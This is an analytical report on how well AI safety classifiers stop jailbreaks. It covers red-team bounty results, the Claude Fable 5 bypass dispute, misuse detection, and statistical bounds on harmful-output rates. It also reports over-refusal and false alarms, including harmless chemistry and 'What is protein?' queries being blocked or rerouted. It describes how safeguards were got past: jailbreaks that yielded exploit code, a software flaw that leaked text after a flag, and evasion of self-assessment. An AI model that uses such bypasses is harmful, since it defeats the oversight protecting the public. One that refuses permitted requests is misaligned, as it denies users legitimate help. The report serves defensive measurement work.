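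The same kind of model, with the same kind of safety training, had given harmful answers to only 14% of the red teamers' prompts. The attacks in the two tests explain most of the difference. For the automated test, the researchers kept only prompts that had worked against a model without safety training. They also made success easier, requiring an answer to cover about a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer instead of earning half the score. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacks and the grading.

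The chemical-weapons version was much more practical than the prototype. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Refusals rose more noticeably for people with questions about chemistry.

Unlike automated attacks, people learn from being blocked. From February 3 to February 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another a borderline case, partly because the entrant had supplied parts of the answer to the last question, and judged that the other two had used methods too specific to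 count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The universal jailbreak came after roughly 3,700 hours of work by 339 participants, somewhat less than the 4,700 hours that had produced none against the prototype. The lower refusal rate could explain the difference, but so could a change in the rules. In the earlier test, red teamers could usually submit a jailbreak once and retry once after feedback. In the demonstration, they received feedback from an automatic grader as they worked.

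Anthropic points out that a real attacker has no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against new attacks. Both points are fair and suggest that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in those respects. It was harder in others, because a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to show Anthropic the jailbreak afterwards.

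The number of participants also depends on who is counted. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, spending over 10,000 hours on it in more than 800,000 chats, but the figure of 339 includes only those who got at least one question answered. One universal jailbreak sounds much worse among 339 capable people than among 13,960 visitors. The smaller group is the better comparison for a company worried about skilled attackers.

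### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four later systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
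|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are far below the prototype's 44%. They include any requests that the systems were right to refuse, so false alarms affect at most the share of traffic shown. The average can hide more frequent false alarms for particular users, as it did with chemistry in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found, for example, that the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

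A vulnerability rate such as one in 198,000 queries measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not an attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer from any given query. Most of those queries were part of a search, and the person who found the jailbreak, after about 30 hours, could then use it on at least six of the eight questions. Once someone has found or bought a jailbreak, the rate is of almost no use in predicting whether their next request will succeed.

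The most convincing improvement is between the first two rows, where letting the classifier read the request along with the answer more than halved the rate. The lead of the last system over the cascade is much shakier. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up one or two vulnerabilities, and the red teamers found one. (How much certainty such small counts allow is the subject of the next section.)

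Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also changed the test. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave red teamers practice questions with their checklists, and began paying extra for more detailed answers. Most of these changes should have helped the red teamers. If so, the last two systems would have done slightly better on the earlier test, unless the new questions were harder to get answered.

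Universal jailbreaks also became harder to find. Red teamers found four against the separate classifiers that got all eight questions answered at half detail, and reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak from the program got all the questions past the cascade and answered in as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. According to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's participants had found none in 569,000 queries. The footnote covers only the cascade, but the last system's clean record comes from the same kind of program, with about a third as many queries, and it would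 be unwise to assume that experts with the same tools would fail against it.

A successful jailbreak may make the model less capable, in which case the attacker may be no better off. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked on the older classifiers, using GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right. It got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability even less.

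### Error rates on labelled text

Most published results for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come from collections of labelled text, where the classifier classifies each example once and nobody revises the text in response to its verdicts.

Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 amount to a miss rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. Google's results for ShieldGemma summarize performance across all thresholds, so a deployer cannot tell from them how many harmful requests the classifier would miss at a given threshold. ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard 3 in the ProbGuard experiment, but that experiment used unfinished answers, so it does not show which classifier makes fewer errors on complete ones.

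A deployer choosing between the two classifiers would need to run both on the same labelled sample of its own traffic, set their thresholds so that both raise false alarms equally often, and then compare how much harmful content each misses. Comparing misses with both thresholds at 0.5 would be misleading, because the stricter classifier would miss less harmful content even if it were no better at recognizing harm.

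If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and Llama Guard 4's error rates on real traffic match those in Meta's test, then out of a million exchanges it would miss 31 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 110,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's last system, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, would refuse about 500 in total. Accuracy alone can't explain such a large difference. Llama Guard covers 14 broad kinds of hazard, while Anthropic's system covers a few rare subjects, and a test set is likely to contain many more borderline examples than ordinary traffic does. A deployer could also raise Llama Guard's threshold to block fewer harmless exchanges, but it would then miss more harmful ones.

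A classifier can score very well when its subject is narrow and the test examples are clear-cut. Anthropic tested a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions on synthetic exchanges, and it caught almost 95% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. That is encouraging for a subject where most questions come from students and patients. But real users write differently from the language model that produced the test examples, and people trying to get past a classifier write differently from both.

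### Failures outside the classifier

A safeguard can also fail because the software around the classifier is faulty. In the 2025 test, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count it against the classifiers, though an attacker could exploit a software error as well as a classifier error. Cunningham and colleagues found more such errors during later development and concluded that security requires reliable infrastructure.

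When Anthropic began using these safeguards in its products in May 2025, it published a report warning that their effectiveness might shift as attackers and defenders adapted to one another. A large failure that began the same month did not involve any such adaptation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

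The cause was a software setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have caught the kind of person the classifiers are meant to stop. The Next Web's figures measure exposure rather than harm, and most of the 133 million exchanges were presumably ordinary work. But without logs, it would be hard to establish afterwards that nobody had misused the access.

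The classifiers could not have blocked a dangerous answer in those exchanges, whatever their miss rate in tests. If 1% of a service's traffic bypasses a classifier that otherwise misses one harmful exchange in 1,000, the bypass will account for most of the misses, assuming harmful requests are spread evenly. The proportion will be higher if attackers know about the bypass.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

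The most public dispute over a classifier failure began in June 2026 and concerned hacking rather than weapons. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards made it suitable for general release. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls them the strongest the company had ever applied to a model, and says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. Anthropic also said at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks.

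At first, users complained mostly about false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system handed the conversation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to another model, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which also noted that nobody outside the company had evaluated the classifier. One session can include many requests, so that figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the earlier tests, but it does suggest that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted people far more often.

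Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

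Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its importance. According to ITPro, the company called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass reached only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, and gave the attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

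There is also a good argument for the government's caution. Understanding AI points out that Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The classifiers were therefore a large part of what kept those abilities from the public, and researchers had found a way around them within days. The output they obtained was harmless, but that is weak evidence about what someone with worse intentions could get by the same method or a similar one. On June 12, officials could not know what else the method could be used to obtain. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, provided the comparison with weaker models only afterwards.

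The two sides were in effect judging the safeguard by different tests. One was whether anyone could bypass it at all, which Fable 5 failed, as would every system in the table above. The other was whether a bypass gave attackers something dangerous that they could not otherwise get, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that this bypass did not. The second test is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a product, but it takes longer to carry out.

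The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says the models have additional limits to address the government's concerns. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

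The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Nobody can measure the share of all jailbreaks that the classifier stops, because nobody has a list of the jailbreaks still to be found. Even with the known technique, a person can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic could notice somebody making 100 of them. The new classifier also raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging, which is a large part of what people use the model for.

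### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is, so Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do, how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain the technique.

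On this scale, a jailbreak that let a novice do what Haiku 4.5 already allows would score low for capability even if it worked every time, while one that sped up expert hackers across many kinds of target would score high. The red-team programs for weapons questions had used a cruder measure. They counted the number of questions answered, so every answer with enough detail was considered equally bad.

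The scale would also determine how quickly Anthropic reacts. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It has opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic later published a fuller draft and asked for criticism from universities, industry and the public. The first two scores depend on what people have already done with a jailbreak, so an early score is best read as a minimum. Amazon's researchers stopped after demonstrating one exploit, and somebody who spent another month on the same technique might have raised its score. The capability score could also fall later, for example if a freely available model caught up.

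### Misuse that the other safeguards missed

Tests count only the failures that testers find and report. To find misuse in real conversations, companies have to search their own traffic. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions into about 30 organizations, with the model doing most of the work by itself. The safeguards as a whole failed, but this case can't be used to calculate a miss rate for any one classifier, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed or gave up.

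*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way of looking for such cases. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This adds little computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the assessment is short.

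The system flags conversations but does not block them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system has been running since June 2026 on a large part of Claude's traffic, and that users do not see the assessments. A miss means investigators are not alerted to a conversation, and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time without interrupting the user.

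On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a language model given written instructions, labeled potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones and falsely flagged 1% of the rest. This is reassuring because the conversations it missed were mostly less urgent.

But these figures measure agreement between two AI systems, and the stronger one also makes mistakes. Suppose the stronger system catches 80% of harmful conversations and everything it flags is harmful. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, or about 62% of all harmful conversations, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the stronger system missed. Its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%. To narrow that range, people would have to review a sample of conversations that neither system had flagged, and the sample would have to be very large if harmful conversations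 are rare.

A 1% false-alarm rate also creates a lot of review work. If one conversation in 1,000 is potentially harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, a million conversations will produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. About 7% of the flagged conversations would deserve attention, which is presumably why the assessment includes a priority. That rate is tolerable for a review queue but would be much too high for automatic blocking in a system meant to refuse 0.05% of traffic.

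Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that the company has used the findings to improve its other classifiers. This is good evidence that self-assessment catches harmful activity that the existing safeguards miss. These failures occurred in ordinary use and were found without anyone submitting a report to claim a reward.

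Self-assessment relies on the same model that the user may just have manipulated, so a jailbreak that persuades Claude that a request is legitimate could also persuade it to assess the conversation as safe. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to evade it. The 78% came from conversations that the stronger classifier could recognize as suspicious, so it may overstate how well self-assessment works against attackers who can deceive both that classifier and Claude.

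## Can red-team results be turned into a bound?

Red teaming produces counts, such as no universal jailbreaks found by 183 people or one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. A standard statistical method can turn such a count into an upper limit on a rate, but it works only if every trial is an independent draw from the population the limit is supposed to cover. Red teaming rarely comes close to meeting that condition.

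### The rule of three and the exact interval

None of the 183 active red teamers whom Sharma and colleagues recruited found a universal jailbreak in the 2025 prototype. Suppose each of them had the same chance, p, of finding one, regardless of what the others did. The chance that all 183 would fail is then (1 − p)^183. If p were 5%, fewer than one test in 10,000 would end with no successes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which 5% of tests would end that way:

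(1 − p)^183 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/183) ≈ 1.6%

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n trials without a success is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attacker in 1,000 would succeed, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 red teamers and no successes.

Even at face value, 1.6% per attacker is not very reassuring. If the true rate were that high, 100 new attackers would have about an 81% chance of at least one success, and anyone who succeeded could share the jailbreak with everyone else.

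When some trials succeed, the usual tool is an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Nazeri and colleagues use it for language models. For x successes in n trials, the two ends of the 95% interval solve these equations:

- Lower end: the chance of x or more successes is 2.5%.
- Upper end: the chance of x or fewer successes is 2.5%.

Both chances come from the binomial distribution, in which exactly k successes have probability C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses this distribution directly instead of the more familiar bell-curve approximation, which works badly when there are only a few successes. With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three gives because the interval allows only a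 2.5% error on each side.

Here are the intervals for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | 95% interval per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
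| Probe followed by an external classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The highest plausible rate in the newest system's interval is about 200 times the lowest. The interval overlaps most of the oldest system's interval, but two intervals can overlap even when the systems really differ, so comparing the counts directly is better.

Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries across the oldest and newest systems. If both systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of being found in the newest system, based on its share of the queries. The chance of finding at most one of the 14 there would be about 15%. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference significant, so the counts alone do not show whether the newest system is more robust. If Anthropic had tested the newest system with 695,000 queries, as it did the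 oldest, and found four vulnerabilities, the figure would have been about 2.5%.

The same calculation for the oldest system and the exchange classifier gives 25%. So although the rate more than halved, the main reason to believe in that improvement is the design, since a classifier that can read the request has more information. The three newer systems all read the request and the answer together. Pooling their results gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers the figure to about 4.5%.

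That is some evidence for the newer design, but it is weaker than it looks because trying several comparisons is likely to produce one that falls below 5%. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic changed the test questions partway through. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of model mattered much, because in earlier work the whole system's robustness depended mostly on the classifiers.

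### How small rates accumulate

The newest system's observed rate is one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 0.5 per 100,000. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the observed rate, a million attempts would produce about five successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A million attempts is plausible, since the 339 active participants in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration had over 300,000 interactions with the system in about a week. But a single observed vulnerability is compatible with a wide range of rates. At the bottom of the interval, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts would be only 12%, and at the top, the expected number of successes would be 28.

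The same arithmetic applies to users who are not attacking the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give one a day, on average, if it received a million queries a day.

They also measured how much repetition matters. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

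Some of that increase may come from the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly labeled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag about 63% of safe requests at least once in 10,000 samples. But a test that samples one answer per request would miss many rare failures.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This estimate doesn't provide a guaranteed upper limit. It also applies only to the exact wording tested, and harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

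### Why red teaming breaks the assumptions

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the attacks that a guardrail misses. The formula requires the malicious examples to be independent draws from one fixed distribution of malicious requests, and the paper states this as a formal assumption. A researcher can meet this requirement by sampling at random from a large collection, but a company that invites people to attack its product can't.

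A thousand variations of one idea are not 1,000 independent trials, because if the idea is hopeless, nearly all of them will fail. Suppose the 198,000 queries against the newest system contained 2,000 distinct ideas (an invented figure). One success in 2,000 ideas would give an upper limit of about 0.28% per idea, which is 100 times the limit per query. The limit per idea is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying new ideas.

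The number of trials depends on who is counted. Dividing by the 405 people Sharma and colleagues invited, instead of the 183 who were active, would lower the upper limit from 1.6% to 0.7%. The difference is larger in Anthropic's public demonstration, where one universal jailbreak among 339 active participants gives an upper limit of 1.6%, but dividing by all 13,960 visitors gives 0.04%.

The query counts have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues included only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but it makes the denominator of the vulnerability rate depend on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier would push more users above the 5% threshold, so more of them would count as red teamers and the vulnerability rate would look lower.

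Red teamers also learn. All four people who got through the public demonstration did so in the last two of its seven days. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of that would have been about 0.7%. People needed the early days to work through the questions and find out what failed. A bound calculated on the fifth day would have applied to attackers with five days' experience, and would have been little use for predicting how the same people would do two days later.

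Measuring effort in hours avoids some of these problems, but the resulting bound is loose. Red teamers spent 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered. By the rule of three, the true rate of such jailbreaks could be as high as one per 580 hours. That is about six times the rate in the 2025 public demonstration, where participants found one universal jailbreak in roughly 3,700 hours. The newest system could therefore still be easier to break than the 2025 one, though the two tests used different questions and rules.

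Red-teaming hours are not interchangeable either. The active red teamers in the 2025 test averaged about 26 hours each, while the one universal jailbreak against the later exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Someone who stops after 26 hours provides no evidence about what they would have found after 100.

Paying red teamers can also lead them to stop searching early, since they earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one. Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each more detailed answer, which helps only a little. A group that wanted a weapon would have a reason other than money to continue.

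The most basic problem is that the sample deliberately excludes the attackers the classifiers are meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues selected their red teamers partly for "demonstrated ethical judgment", which is the right way to choose people for such work.

New attackers may also have better tools, like the experts outside the bounty program who found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. Inside the program, 569,000 queries had produced no universal jailbreak with fully detailed answers, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 190,000 queries. That limit applies only to queries like those in the program, so the experts' success does not contradict it.

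### Certifying a chosen set of conversations

One way to make the statistics valid is to choose a distribution of attacks in advance and have a computer draw from it at random. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for conversations with several questions, using a method they call C3LLM.

Their main tests cover 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they used language models to write related questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. A conversation is a sequence of five questions. They defined four rules for choosing the sequence, and each rule gives every possible conversation a definite probability. One rule picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak, two follow the links, and the fourth also considers whether the model refused the previous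 question.

For each goal and rule, the researchers drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information, and then calculated the Clopper–Pearson interval. The 50 draws are independent, even under the rule that reacts to refusals, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, whereas human red teamers remember what worked in earlier attempts.

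Here are the median ends of the 95% intervals under the rule that reacts to refusals:

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
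| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest result, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5% on cybercrime under the random rule with jailbreaks. Fixed tests made some of these models look much safer. When the researchers put the same questions to DeepSeek-R1 one at a time, the share of harmful answers was more than five percentage points below the certified lower limit in 157 of the 160 cybercrime cases.

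These intervals are wide but still separate the best models from the worst, which the red-team counts above could not do for Anthropic's systems. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a plain-language account by members of the same team, criticizes ordinary benchmarks for giving a single score without an interval. The researchers attribute Nova Premier's low risk largely to its built-in guardrails, which often blocked the conversation. Amazon makes Nova and employs three of the paper's six authors, so an outside replication would be useful.

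The lowest upper limit is still 7.1%. No model could have scored lower, because the formula gives 7.1% even when none of the 50 conversations is harmful. Certifying a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a harmful answer, and certifying a rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so dozens of the 1,632 intervals (68 goals × four rules × six models) could be wrong. Because GPT-4o judged the answers, the certified rate is strictly the chance that GPT-4o would label a conversation harmful.

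The limits also depend on the chosen rule, which an attacker need not follow. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval for cybercrime was 2.8% to 20.5% under the random rule with jailbreaks, but 19.5% to 46.7% under the rule that reacts to refusals.

A skilled attacker can always use the researchers' rule, so the lower limit of the interval also holds for the best that such an attacker could do. The upper limit may not hold, because a better strategy could exceed it.

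### A lower bound that needs no luck

If harmful answers are rare, a sample will usually contain none, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit will then be zero. Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound above zero for a single request by searching for a harmful answer and calculating its probability exactly, instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token and is far too large to search completely. But the total chance of a harmful answer must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the separate harmful branches the search finds. If it finds three, with probabilities of 10, 5 and 2 in 100 million, the lower bound is 17 in 100 million.

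Once the text in a branch is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the search can stop there and add the branch's entire probability to the bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to guess which branches are worth exploring. A bad guess wastes computation and makes the bound lower than it could have been, but the bound is still true. It needs no confidence level because the search involves no random sampling.

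One experiment gave Llama 3.2 3B a request about explosives and used a word filter that counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Sampling and search were each limited to 1,000 tokens. Sampling produced no harmful answers, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to about 5%. The search gave a proven lower bound of about four in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a differently worded request, the proven lower bound was two in 100 trillion, while sampling gave an upper limit of 26%.

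Phi-4's tiny lower bound doesn't show that it is safer, because the search may have missed its most likely harmful answers. Everything found about Phi-4 is consistent with a true probability of 20%. A low lower bound proves almost nothing, since even a model that always gave harmful answers would satisfy a lower bound of zero. A high lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe by some standard, and developers can use the harmful answers found in the search to retrain it. The word filter limits what either result shows, because an answer that merely names a chemical falls far short of usable instructions.

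A later revision of *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism, that a one-sided bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Its method also explores the tree, starting with the most probable branches, but it tracks safe answers as well as harmful ones. If it has confirmed that answers with a total probability of 60% are safe and answers with 5% are harmful, the remaining 35% is unresolved, so the chance of a harmful answer is between 5% and 40%. Further searching can only narrow this range.

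The method can therefore certify some requests as safe by a chosen standard. In a test with 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving a non-toxic answer. For the small model Qwen3-4B, they certified 142 prompts as safe and 54 as risky, and left 104 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. For Gemma 3 12B, they certified only one prompt as safe and 281 as risky.

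A standard that allows up to 10% toxic answers would be far too lax for weapons questions, and a stricter one would require the search to resolve much more of the tree. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial product. The toxicity test limited answers to 32 tokens, or about two sentences, and the computation the search needs rises steeply with length. The detailed instructions that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block would be much longer than that.

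## Can a classifier be set to guarantee a low average rate of harm?

Searching through a model's possible answers takes minutes for a single prompt. A deployer who just wants to limit how often harmful exchanges get through needs only a classifier that gives scores and a sample of past exchanges that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The usual method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed in *Conformal Risk Control* for any model with a setting, such as a classifier's threshold, that makes its output more or less cautious.

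### Choosing the threshold

The deployer takes n labelled exchanges that the classifier did not train on (the papers call them a calibration set). At any given threshold, an exchange has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and scores too low for the system to block it, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The average loss is therefore the share of all n exchanges that are misses. The deployer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

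n/(n+1) × average loss + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where α is the target rate. Since n times the average loss is the number of misses, the condition is the same as (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose a deployer has 2,000 labelled exchanges, 40 of them harmful, and wants at most 0.1% of exchanges to be misses. The bound adds one to both the misses and the exchanges, so one miss gives 2/2,001, just under 0.1%, and two misses give 3/2,001, which exceeds the limit. If the lowest scores among the 40 harmful exchanges are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.20, the deployer sets the threshold just below 0.12, and the system misses the exchange at 0.03 and blocks the other 39.

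The harmless exchanges don't affect where the threshold is set. Their scores only determine how many of them are blocked. If the classifier's scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the guarantee would hold just as well as for a good classifier, but the second-lowest of 40 harmful scores would be around 0.05, so the system would have to block about 95% of harmless exchanges.

Very low targets need many labelled exchanges, because the left side of the condition is at least 1/(n+1) even with no misses. For a target of 0.1%, no threshold satisfies the condition with 998 or fewer labelled exchanges, so the method blocks everything. The middle column of this table shows the smallest labelled set for each target, assuming no misses. The last column is for a stronger guarantee, explained below.

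| Target | Labelled exchanges, guarantee on average | Labelled exchanges, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

At one exchange a minute, labelling 999,999 of them would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the labelled exchanges and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

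If the deployer knew the label of the next exchange, they could choose the highest threshold at which misses make up at most α of all n + 1 exchanges. The next exchange is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1, so its chance of being a miss would be at most α. The deployer doesn't know the label, so the formula adds 1 to count the next exchange as a miss, which is the worst case. This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never turns a blocked exchange into a miss, so the chance stays at or below α.

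The argument does not require calibrated scores, which is the method's main attraction for anyone using Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

The argument requires that stricter settings never add harm, which may not hold in practice. Suppose a blocked request goes to a second model, as happens with Claude Fable 5, and the second model sometimes gives a harmful answer where the first would have refused. Lowering the threshold would then create some new harmful answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the requirement, the true rate can be close to 100% whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by counting an exchange as a miss if it would be one at the chosen threshold or at any stricter one, but the system may then block far more than it needs to.

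Near-copies in the labelled set, like those among red-team queries, provide less evidence than separate cases. A deployer can avoid this by taking only one exchange from each conversation.

### Some deployers will be unlucky

The guarantee is an average over both future exchanges and the labelled samples that a deployer might have drawn, so the rate for any one sample can exceed the target. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to adjust a model that marks growths in pictures of the gut, so that it would miss at most 10% of the affected area on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% in many of the divisions.

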